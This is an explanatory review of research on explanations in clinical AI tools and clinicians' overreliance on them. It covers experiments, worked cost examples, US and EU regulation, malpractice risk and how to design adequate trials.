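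Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. A tool that is right on 80% of films gives four right answers for every wrong one. If a design makes radiologists accept one percentage point fewer of the right answers, it must also make them accept at least four points fewer of the wrong ones, or they will make more mistakes overall. The balance changes if some mistakes matter more than others. For example, a hospital might accept several extra false alarms to avoid missing one collapsed lung.

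Verifying an AI's answer takes effort, and cognitive forcing addresses this by requiring radiologists to look at the film first. It doesn't make them check the AI's answer once they see it. The general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions before seeing fictitious AI output still became much less accurate when that output was wrong.

The order may still matter. The skin-disease research by Xu and colleagues provides weak evidence that physicians defer more to an AI when they read its written explanation first. But many of those physicians seemed to prefer their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's correct one. Asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could make this worse, since people may defend an answer they have already given.

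### Showing the case for more than one diagnosis

Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer altogether. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 16 orthopaedic doctors: ten spine specialists and six residents (doctors still training in the specialty). The doctors looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. For each one, the doctor recorded a diagnosis and then saw three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two with the same diagnosis the doctor had given and one with the opposite. The doctor then gave a final answer. The researchers call this "frictional AI" because it deliberately makes the decision take more thought.

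Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 mistakes and making five new ones. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that a reliable test of such a small effect would need about 6,000 decisions.

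Based on the rates in the paper, the specialists corrected ten mistakes and made two new ones, while the residents corrected one and made three. Yet the residents rated the similar cases as more useful. The researchers suggest that residents may have fixated on their first answer, but the residents changed only four diagnoses, which is too few to explain with confidence.

The similar cases could also be misleading. One X-ray contained a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, and the most similar cases the software found had no fracture. Those cases might have led a doctor who had spotted the fracture to decide there was none.

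The AI tool in this experiment gave no answers, so participants could neither accept a wrong one nor benefit from a right one. The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours gained 5.2 points from an AI's prediction alone, more than twice the gain in this experiment. The tasks differed, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest how much a hospital might give up by hiding an accurate AI's answers.

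Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a "judicial" display, in which the AI presents arguments for both sides and the clinician decides between them. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists first diagnosed 18 difficult spine X-rays on their own. They then saw two heatmaps of each X-ray, one supporting a fracture and one supporting no fracture, and could change their answer. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, explains that such arguments are meant to persuade and need not be factual. One of the two heatmaps always supports the wrong diagnosis, and the clinician has to work out which one.

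A statistical test ruled out a meaningful loss of accuracy when clinicians used the two heatmaps, compared with working without them. Experienced clinicians improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), but less experienced ones did not. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that comparing two explanations may have been too much mental work for the less experienced clinicians. Of all participants, 57% rated the display useful.

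The experiment on the judicial display compared 16 clinicians using the display with the same clinicians working without AI. Ud Din and colleagues incorrectly write that the display improved accuracy compared with an ordinary AI recommendation, and they list ten clinicians instead of 16. Fregosi planned to compare the two in a later study of at least 50 clinicians and students, and predicted that the ordinary recommendation would produce more accurate diagnoses. Fregosi expected the main benefits of the judicial display to be a stronger sense of control and responsibility, and possibly more confidence in the final decision.

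Of the six imaging studies that tested safety, Ud Din and colleagues counted only the two spine experiments as positive. Both came from the same research group and covered the same kind of diagnosis. Neither measured how often clinicians accepted wrong AI advice, so they can't show that either design reduces overreliance.

Ud Din and colleagues argue that example-based explanations help because clinicians have to compare alternatives. That may depend on whether the examples include a real alternative. In the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues, all the similar images had the diagnosis the AI had given. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of members of the public fell slightly more with those images than with the prediction alone. The spine doctors, by contrast, always saw at least one case with the opposite diagnosis.

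Showing disagreement may also make people doubt correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people relied less on the AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. It also cites a more encouraging result, in which inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. This may be because an inconsistency, like the maze path that crosses a wall, is a visible flaw in a particular answer, whereas a reader who sees two conflicting opinions knows only that one of them must be wrong.

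More recent tools can set out several interpretations in words. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents interpret patient-recorded health data and clinicians can see where the agents disagreed. Clinicians rated it slightly higher as a clinical reference than a single-agent version (4.68 against 4.34), but the difference was not significant. One clinician said that the system "did not hide the uncertainty". But some felt more comfortable using it even when they had not inspected every step, because they could see that its output covered several perspectives. Clinicians who are reassured by seeing that the agents disagreed, but don't read the disagreement itself, may rely on the AI more.

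### Showing an altered image

Counterfactual images are another way to compare alternatives. The radiologist sees the patient's film beside a copy altered so that the tool would classify it as healthy. If the two differ at the shoulder and not in the lung, the radiologist has reason to doubt the tool's diagnosis of pneumonia.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) developed a method for producing counterfactual images and tested it on 118 people who were not medical experts. According to Ud Din and colleagues, each person saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution explanation, produced by LIME or by a method that traces the model's output back through its layers. People who saw counterfactual images understood the AI better, trusted it more and were more satisfied with the explanations.

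The experiment was unusually well designed for this field, with random assignment and a sample size calculated in advance. But higher trust could mean more overreliance, and the review doesn't list the experiment among those that explicitly tested safety. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactual images are safer than an answer with no explanation. Radiologists might also respond differently, since they know what a healthy lung looks like and could notice an unrealistic alteration that the public would miss.

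### Explaining the answer through clinical findings

A concept-based explanation gives the radiologist specific findings to check. Suppose the tool outputs "pneumonia" and lists "cloudy area in the right lung: present" and "enlarged heart: absent". The radiologist looks at the heart, sees that it is enlarged, and reconsiders the diagnosis. A heatmap over the cloudy area would not have drawn attention to the heart.

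The largest clinical test of this approach covers six hospitals. In that study, according to Ud Din and colleagues, Bashir and colleagues (2025) asked 46 clinicians to assess explanations from an AI tool for fetal growth scans. The explanations marked anatomical landmarks and commented on image quality. Clinicians found the anatomical outlines useful in 72.4% of cases.

That is good evidence that clinicians in different hospitals like this kind of explanation. According to the review, the study measured understanding and usefulness but not diagnostic decisions or safety, so it does not show whether landmarks help clinicians notice wrong advice.

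Ud Din and colleagues describe a smaller study in which Gallée and colleagues (2024) showed six clinicians scores for clinical attributes, along with typical examples. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The study is too small to estimate how common this problem is, but it is a reason to test for it.

Letting clinicians correct a tool's intermediate findings might work better than only displaying them. For example, a radiologist could change "enlarged heart" from absent to present, and the tool would recalculate the diagnosis. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) in which showing people a model's intermediate findings made them agree with it more but did not make them more accurate. Their agreement matched how well the model was performing only when they could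 change the findings.

### Showing the source evidence

Some tools let people check the material behind an answer instead of asking them to judge the AI's reasoning. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Show me the evidence*, a non-clinical experiment with 208 online workers. Each person saw eight claims, one at a time, with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Everyone could click to open two source documents. They then had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

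People rated the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate. They found explanations most helpful when the AI was right or highly certain. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

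Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show whether access to them reduced overreliance. A careful person might also do more research even when they think the AI's answer is probably right, so choosing to do more research isn't the same as rejecting the answer.

The researchers' trial sessions suggest that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. The first participants had unlimited time and spent so much of it on the documents that they paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then added the time limit and changed the question so that people would have to consider the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people had to follow links to outside sources and opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Overreliance in that work was still lower when answers came with sources. However, the researchers had chosen reliable sources,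 and people may have responded to the sources' names without reading them.

For the chest X-ray tool, the most important evidence is already on the screen. Links to source documents would be more useful for a tool that summarises a long patient record. If the tool wrote "previous scan showed heart failure", a click could open the sentence in the old report. The radiologist could then check the statement quickly, but still wouldn't know about other reports that the tool had left out.

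### Showing the AI's record on similar cases

A tool could also show when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this in a non-clinical experiment with 272 people. Participants read a table of facts about a person, such as age, job and education, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 40 judgements after ten practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

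One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's prediction, either by itself or with one extra piece of information: its overall accuracy, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. To produce the last figure, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. The second model sorted people into categories, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for each person's category.

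People working alone were right 78.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction raised this to 79.0%, and also seeing its overall accuracy raised it to 79.6%, but neither improvement was significant. People who also saw the AI's confidence were right 82.5% of the time, and those who saw its record on similar people were right 81.5% of the time. Both groups did significantly better than people working alone, and slightly better than someone who accepted every prediction.

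The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that the extra information gave a useful warning on four and false reassurance on the other four. The table shows the factor by which each kind of information changed the odds of accepting the AI's prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

| Added information | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
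| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Record on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

A low score on similar people made participants less likely to accept a wrong prediction, and a high score made them more likely to accept one. Across all wrong predictions, the effect was not significant. The clearest gain was that participants accepted more correct predictions.

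The overall accuracy figure was the same for every prediction, so it couldn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It made them more likely to accept right predictions. They also accepted more wrong ones, but those increases could have been due to chance. If the chest X-ray tool displays "80% accurate" beside every diagnosis, a radiologist has no more reason to question a wrong diagnosis than a right one.

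*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these findings to physicians. It describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, people who saw the record were more likely to accept those wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction alone, so the results don't support the claim if it means the record helped people resist them. A confidence score increased acceptance more than the record did, but the difference between the two was not significant.

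Fregosi describes a similar pattern in another experiment on confidence scores. Accurate scores improved decisions and reduced automation bias, while misleading ones led people to follow wrong advice or ignore correct advice. How much any such warning helps therefore depends on how well it identifies the AI's mistakes. The second model in the income experiment distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time.

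A medical version might display "right on 62% of films like this one". Someone would have to decide what counts as a similar film, and rare conditions might have too few past cases for a reliable figure. The record could also be out of date or come from another hospital. Radiologists often don't find out for days, if ever, whether a diagnosis was correct, so they would have less chance than the participants to learn how much weight to give the figure.

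### Splitting the advice by type of data

Some AI tools combine several kinds of data. A tool might read a chest X-ray and blood results, then give a single diagnosis. If it also showed what each source suggested, a doctor might notice that the X-ray pointed to pneumonia while the blood results did not.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea in a non-clinical experiment with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person looked at 16 advertisements with photographs, technical details and a price, and decided whether each price was reasonable. Everyone saw an overall answer from an AI, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw two separate answers, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Some people in each half also saw written explanations.

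Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a significant difference, while rejection of wrong advice stayed near 40%.

Separate answers raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, separate answers would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 55% of the time.

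Almost all of the effect came from cars for which the two separate answers agreed.

| | Overall answer only | With separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate answers agree** | | |
| Accepts right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Separate answers disagree** | | |
| Accepts right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People seem to have taken agreement between the AI's two answers as a sign that it was right. But the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was no more accurate when its answers agreed than when they disagreed. The answers also weren't independent, because the same language model, GPT-5.1, had produced both.

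The participants' response was still understandable, because they could not have known that the agreement was uninformative, and two sources that agree are often more reliable than one. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, but this result is based on only eight advertisements, so a few unusual cars could have affected it.

The researchers suggest displaying the separate answers only when they disagree, which would avoid the false reassurance. But showing disagreement hardly changed people's decisions in this experiment. Participants may not have known what the disagreement meant, because the screen didn't show whether the AI was less reliable in those cases. A hospital could check this on past patients and, if so, tell the doctor: "When the film and blood results disagree, this tool is right 55% of the time."

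## When should a clinical tool show an explanation, and how should it be tested?

A clinical tool can show an explanation with every answer, only on request, only when the clinician and the AI disagree, only when the AI is uncertain, or not at all.

Showing an explanation every time is the simplest option, but clinicians often don't read them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews that Naiseh and colleagues held with 16 physicians and pharmacists about explanations for cancer prescribing. Some skipped the explanations because they delayed the decision or seemed redundant or irrelevant. Others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In the same team's later study of 41 practitioners and chemotherapy prescriptions, participants were more inclined to accept recommendations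 that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones.

Showing an explanation only on request saves time for clinicians who don't open it. But few clinicians are likely to open one when the tool agrees with them, even if both are wrong.

A tool that shows explanations only after a disagreement needs to get the radiologist's own diagnosis first. Suppose a radiologist is right on 85 of 100 yes/no films, the tool is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 29 films, so the radiologist will see 29 explanations instead of 100. They will both be wrong on three films, and no explanation will appear for those. The real number of shared mistakes would probably be higher, because some films are hard for both people and software.

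The disagreements are a bigger problem. The radiologist is right on 17 of the 29 and the tool on 12. If explanations persuaded the radiologist to switch on 30% of these films, regardless of who was right, the radiologist would correct about four mistakes and make about five new ones. The same rate of switching would help a trainee who is right on only 65 films, because the tool would be right in 28 of their 41 disagreements.

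Showing explanations only when the AI is uncertain is consistent with the retinal study by Taly and colleagues, in which heatmaps helped with some uncertain cases. But this approach doesn't help clinicians catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. Clinicians may also learn that a missing explanation means high confidence, and check those answers less.

A tool can be useful without explaining its predictions, since the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours got nearly all their benefit from the prediction alone. It can still show which data it used and how often it has been right. But the clinician loses the occasional obvious clue that a prediction may be wrong, such as a heatmap highlighting the patient's shoulder.

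### A bed, an X-ray and a drug dose

Suppose a tool recommends moving a patient to bed 12 and gives the reason "no longer needs heart monitoring". A ward nurse can check this against the record in about ten seconds. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time and undoing a bad move takes five minutes, then under the cost-benefit model a check saves an average of 0.02 × 300 = 6 seconds. That is less time than the check takes, so most nurses would sensibly skip it. An explanation on request is enough for these moves. For the few bed assignments that are dangerous, such as putting a patient with an infection in a shared bay, the tool should always display the one relevant fact ("positive flu test, needs isolation").

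The second case is a chest X-ray with hazy shadows that could mean pneumonia or heart failure. The tool outputs "pneumonia" with a heatmap over the haze. Looking at the heatmap takes seconds but can't show which condition is causing the haze. If a clinician wrongly accepts the tool's answer, the patient might get antibiotics and extra fluid, which can make heart failure worse, and wait longer for the drugs that would help.

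For this film, the radiologist should probably record a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. The tool could then show the patient's previous film and list findings that distinguish the two diagnoses, such as heart size, so that the radiologist can check both. The heatmap could stay hidden unless the radiologist asks which areas of the film influenced the tool's answer. If the findings still don't settle the diagnosis, the useful next step is another test, such as a blood test for heart failure, which an explanation of the AI's answer can't replace.

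In the third case, an intensive-care tool recommends a higher dose of a vasopressor for a patient with sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the main reason. The doctor can confirm that the pressure is low, but not that it justifies this dose rather than half of it. In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, a list like this didn't change how much the AI's recommendation influenced doctors. The doctor may have to decide within minutes, and too high a dose can cut off the blood supply to the fingers or bowel.

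The high stakes here justify more checking, but the doctor needs information that is quick to check. The tool should always show the readings it used and when staff took them, so that the doctor can notice a pressure reading from a sensor that has slipped. It should also show the current dose and the usual safe range, and ask for a second confirmation of any dose outside that range. The list of influential measurements can go in the record for later review. A vasopressor also acts within minutes, so the doctor can watch the blood pressure and adjust the dose. A chemotherapy dose can't be corrected this way, but a pharmacist usually has time to check it first.

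These are inferences from experiments that mostly compared always showing an explanation with never showing one, so a hospital would still have to test the display it chose.

### Should every tool have to explain itself?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions, and that thorough validation matters more. Validation means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to build it, ideally at several hospitals. Doctors already rely on similar evidence when they prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

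Amann and colleagues collect further arguments on this side. Clinicians may care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it. Experts disagree about the right answer for some decisions, so it is unclear what an explanation would have to show. A vendor could also design explanations that are accurate but leave out embarrassing details, a practice known as "fairwashing". A rule requiring explanations would give every vendor a reason to supply one, whether or not it helped anyone.

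People who want explanations to be required argue first that they are needed for accountability. If a patient is harmed, the hospital has to find out what went wrong, and a model's 94% score in testing doesn't explain what happened to that patient. They also argue that clinicians and patients need reasons in order to contest a mistake, and that a doctor who can't say why a treatment was recommended can't properly inform the patient. Amann and colleagues add that explanations can expose a model that treats some groups unfairly, and note that some writers consider explainability an ethical requirement in medicine.

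Validation can't resolve all of this, because a model that is right on 94% of patients is still wrong on 6%, and the figure doesn't show which ones. But an explanation often doesn't show this either, and an unfaithful one gives the investigator, the doctor and the patient a false reason for the output. An investigator would usually learn more from a log of the input, the output and the software version, which the hospital can keep whether or not clinicians see an explanation. A patient can be told what the tool found, how often it is right and why the doctor agreed with it.

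The emergency-call system in Copenhagen is a good test of both positions. Protocol requires a dispatcher who gets an alert to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. This checks the alert directly, without an explanation, and takes only seconds, which matters because survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. A defender of explanations can fairly reply that one might have persuaded the dispatchers to act on more of the alerts. But cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, so even a good system will produce many false alarms, and an explanation that made dispatchers take all alerts more seriously would also make them spend more time on those.

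Amann and colleagues conclude that each tool needs its own assessment, covering who uses it, in what setting, and what part it plays in the decision. They also note that the European Commission's expert group on AI considered explainability useful but not necessary for trustworthy AI, as long as developers of unexplained systems offer other kinds of transparency. This position is easier to defend than a general requirement for explanations. The best argument for requiring them applies to audits and investigations, where people have time to check them, and it doesn't follow that a clinician should see one during every decision.

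### What US and EU rules require in late 2026

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. The agency made a minor correction later that month.

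Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Under the fourth criterion, it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

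The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating which inputs the software needs and describing in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected in the data. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion, partly because it doesn't disclose the key variables behind its recommendation. The FDA also warns against information overload and advises putting the most relevant information first, with further detail available.

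Software must meet this condition only to avoid device regulation. Our chest X-ray tool is a device however good its explanations are, because it analyses an image. Most software for urgent decisions is also a device, such as a tool that uses a patient's blood level of the heart drug digoxin to recommend an antidote. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the language that made urgent software fail the third criterion automatically, and added urgency as a consideration under the fourth. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

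That reasoning fits the evidence on the effort of checking, but the FDA supports its claim that urgency increases automation bias with only one reference, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The fourth criterion also relies on clinicians using the information they are given. A tool could meet the criterion by listing key variables, and clinicians could still accept the same wrong answers.

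The European Union's AI Act will impose broader duties on high-risk systems. *Article 13*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with clear and complete instructions. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation methods among the ways to meet these duties, but the article does not prescribe heatmaps, SHAP charts or any other method.

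The human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current as of 27 July 2026, require providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since a radiologist can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis. The article doesn't set a maximum rate of overreliance or prescribe a test for it.

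These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A model on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the Act's requirements still apply directly to such devices.

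That could change again under a Commission proposal from December 2025, which would make the medical device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament is due to vote on reforming those rules in December 2026, Redacción Médica reports in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

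### Legal risk for doctors who disagree with AI

Being allowed to override an AI helps doctors less if they fear being sued for doing so. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research in *NEJM AI* by Bernstein and colleagues, who presented simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, though Bettelheim doesn't give the percentages for those cases.

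In these cases, when the AI agreed with the radiologist, both had missed the bleed or the cancer. So a doctor who accepts a wrong "normal" from the AI may be safer in court than one who overrides a correct warning. A doctor who accepts a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan, but is less likely to be sued. Doctors may therefore have a legal reason to agree with the AI in both situations. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves.

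An explanation might add to the pressure, because the patient's lawyer could show the jury a stored heatmap with a bright patch over the bleed. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a heatmap in the wrong place could equally help the doctor's defence. Mock jurors who read a summary were less likely to find against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which is another reason to record it. A real jury might decide differently, and experts told Bettelheim there are few legal precedents.

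### What an adequate test looks like

A design team can't assume that a well-meant display will help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which a design change improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect.

The most important comparison is between clinicians who see only the AI's answer and clinicians who see the same answer with an explanation. A third group working without AI shows whether the tool helps. Researchers should assign clinicians or cases to these conditions at random. If each clinician works in more than one condition, the order should vary between clinicians.

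The test also needs to include cases where the tool's advice is wrong. It is best to use mistakes the tool actually made, with the explanations it produced for them, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. The number of wrong answers is a compromise. If every second film comes with a wrong answer, clinicians may become more suspicious than they would be in practice, but at a realistic error rate of 5%, a clinician who reads 40 films would see only two.

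Researchers should then report how often clinicians accepted right advice and wrong advice. A hospital can use both rates to work out the effect at its own tool's accuracy. Researchers should also split the results by case difficulty, which a separate group of clinicians can establish by reading the cases without AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' trust, and half reported an increase, but trust ratings can't replace acceptance rates.

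Such testing takes more clinicians than most studies recruit. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of a tool's wrong answers when it gives no explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% when it gives one. If they compare separate groups, each group must make about 355 decisions on wrong answers. That requires 36 clinicians per group if each clinician sees ten wrong answers.

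Even 36 clinicians per group is too few, because ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten decisions by different people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are to each other. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs about 68 clinicians. The study would need fewer if the same clinicians worked in both conditions, but testing for the same effect separately in easy and hard cases would roughly double the number.

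### Do long experiments cause overreliance?

Asking each clinician to read more films is cheaper than recruiting more clinicians, but tired people may stop checking the AI's advice. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues note that experiments reporting overreliance typically gave people between 20 and 50 tasks in a row. They suspected that the long series might itself be causing the overreliance.

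They tested this in a non-clinical experiment with 47 people, using the same kind of task as the biography experiment. Each person classified 50 biographies in ten blocks of five, with one wrong AI answer in every block. Some did all 50 in one session, while the others did one block at a time, at least an hour apart, through links sent to their phones. About half of each group saw highlighted words as explanations.

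In the single session, participants accepted about 47% of the AI's wrong answers in the first block and 60% in the last, according to the fitted trend. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to ten. They may have stopped making an effort, but they may also have come to trust the AI more as they got used to it, which would happen in a hospital too.

The short sessions should have distinguished between these possibilities, but they didn't. In one of the two analyses, people in short sessions accepted more wrong answers overall than people in the long session. Their overreliance fell slightly over time when they saw no explanations and rose when they did. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about that difference because each condition had roughly a dozen people. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome as the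 long one.

The criticism is therefore plausible but unproven, and it applies more to some findings than to others. A long series could inflate the overall rate of overreliance without changing the difference between answers given with and without explanations, since both groups would be equally tired. But if tired people skipped the explanations before anything else, that difference would be biased too.

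A test should present about as many cases in a row as clinicians see in their work. A radiologist may read 50 films in a row on an ordinary morning, so a test with five films would miss the effect of that routine. An intensive-care doctor adjusts doses a few at a time between other duties, so 50 simulated patients in one sitting would be unrealistic. Researchers should also report whether clinicians accept wrong advice more or less often in the last cases than in the first.

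### Following the tool into practice

Clinicians in an experiment know they are being watched and won't be sued for overriding the AI, so a hospital should keep measuring how explanations affect diagnoses after it installs the tool. It could show explanations on some randomly chosen days and only the AI's answers on others, and record the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's answer and the final report.

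It would be unethical to deliberately give radiologists wrong advice about real patients, so the hospital would have to wait for the tool's own mistakes and identify them from later scans, tests or diagnoses. If the tool is wrong on 5% of films, collecting 355 wrong answers in each group takes about 7,100 films with explanations and 7,100 without. A hospital that reads 200 chest films a day would need about ten weeks, and longer once it corrected for repeated decisions by the same radiologists. Confirming the diagnoses would take more time, and may be impossible for patients who never return.

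The results would apply only to the version of the tool tested. An update can change how often the tool is wrong, which mistakes it makes and how convincing its explanations are, so the hospital would need to repeat at least part of the comparison after each major update.
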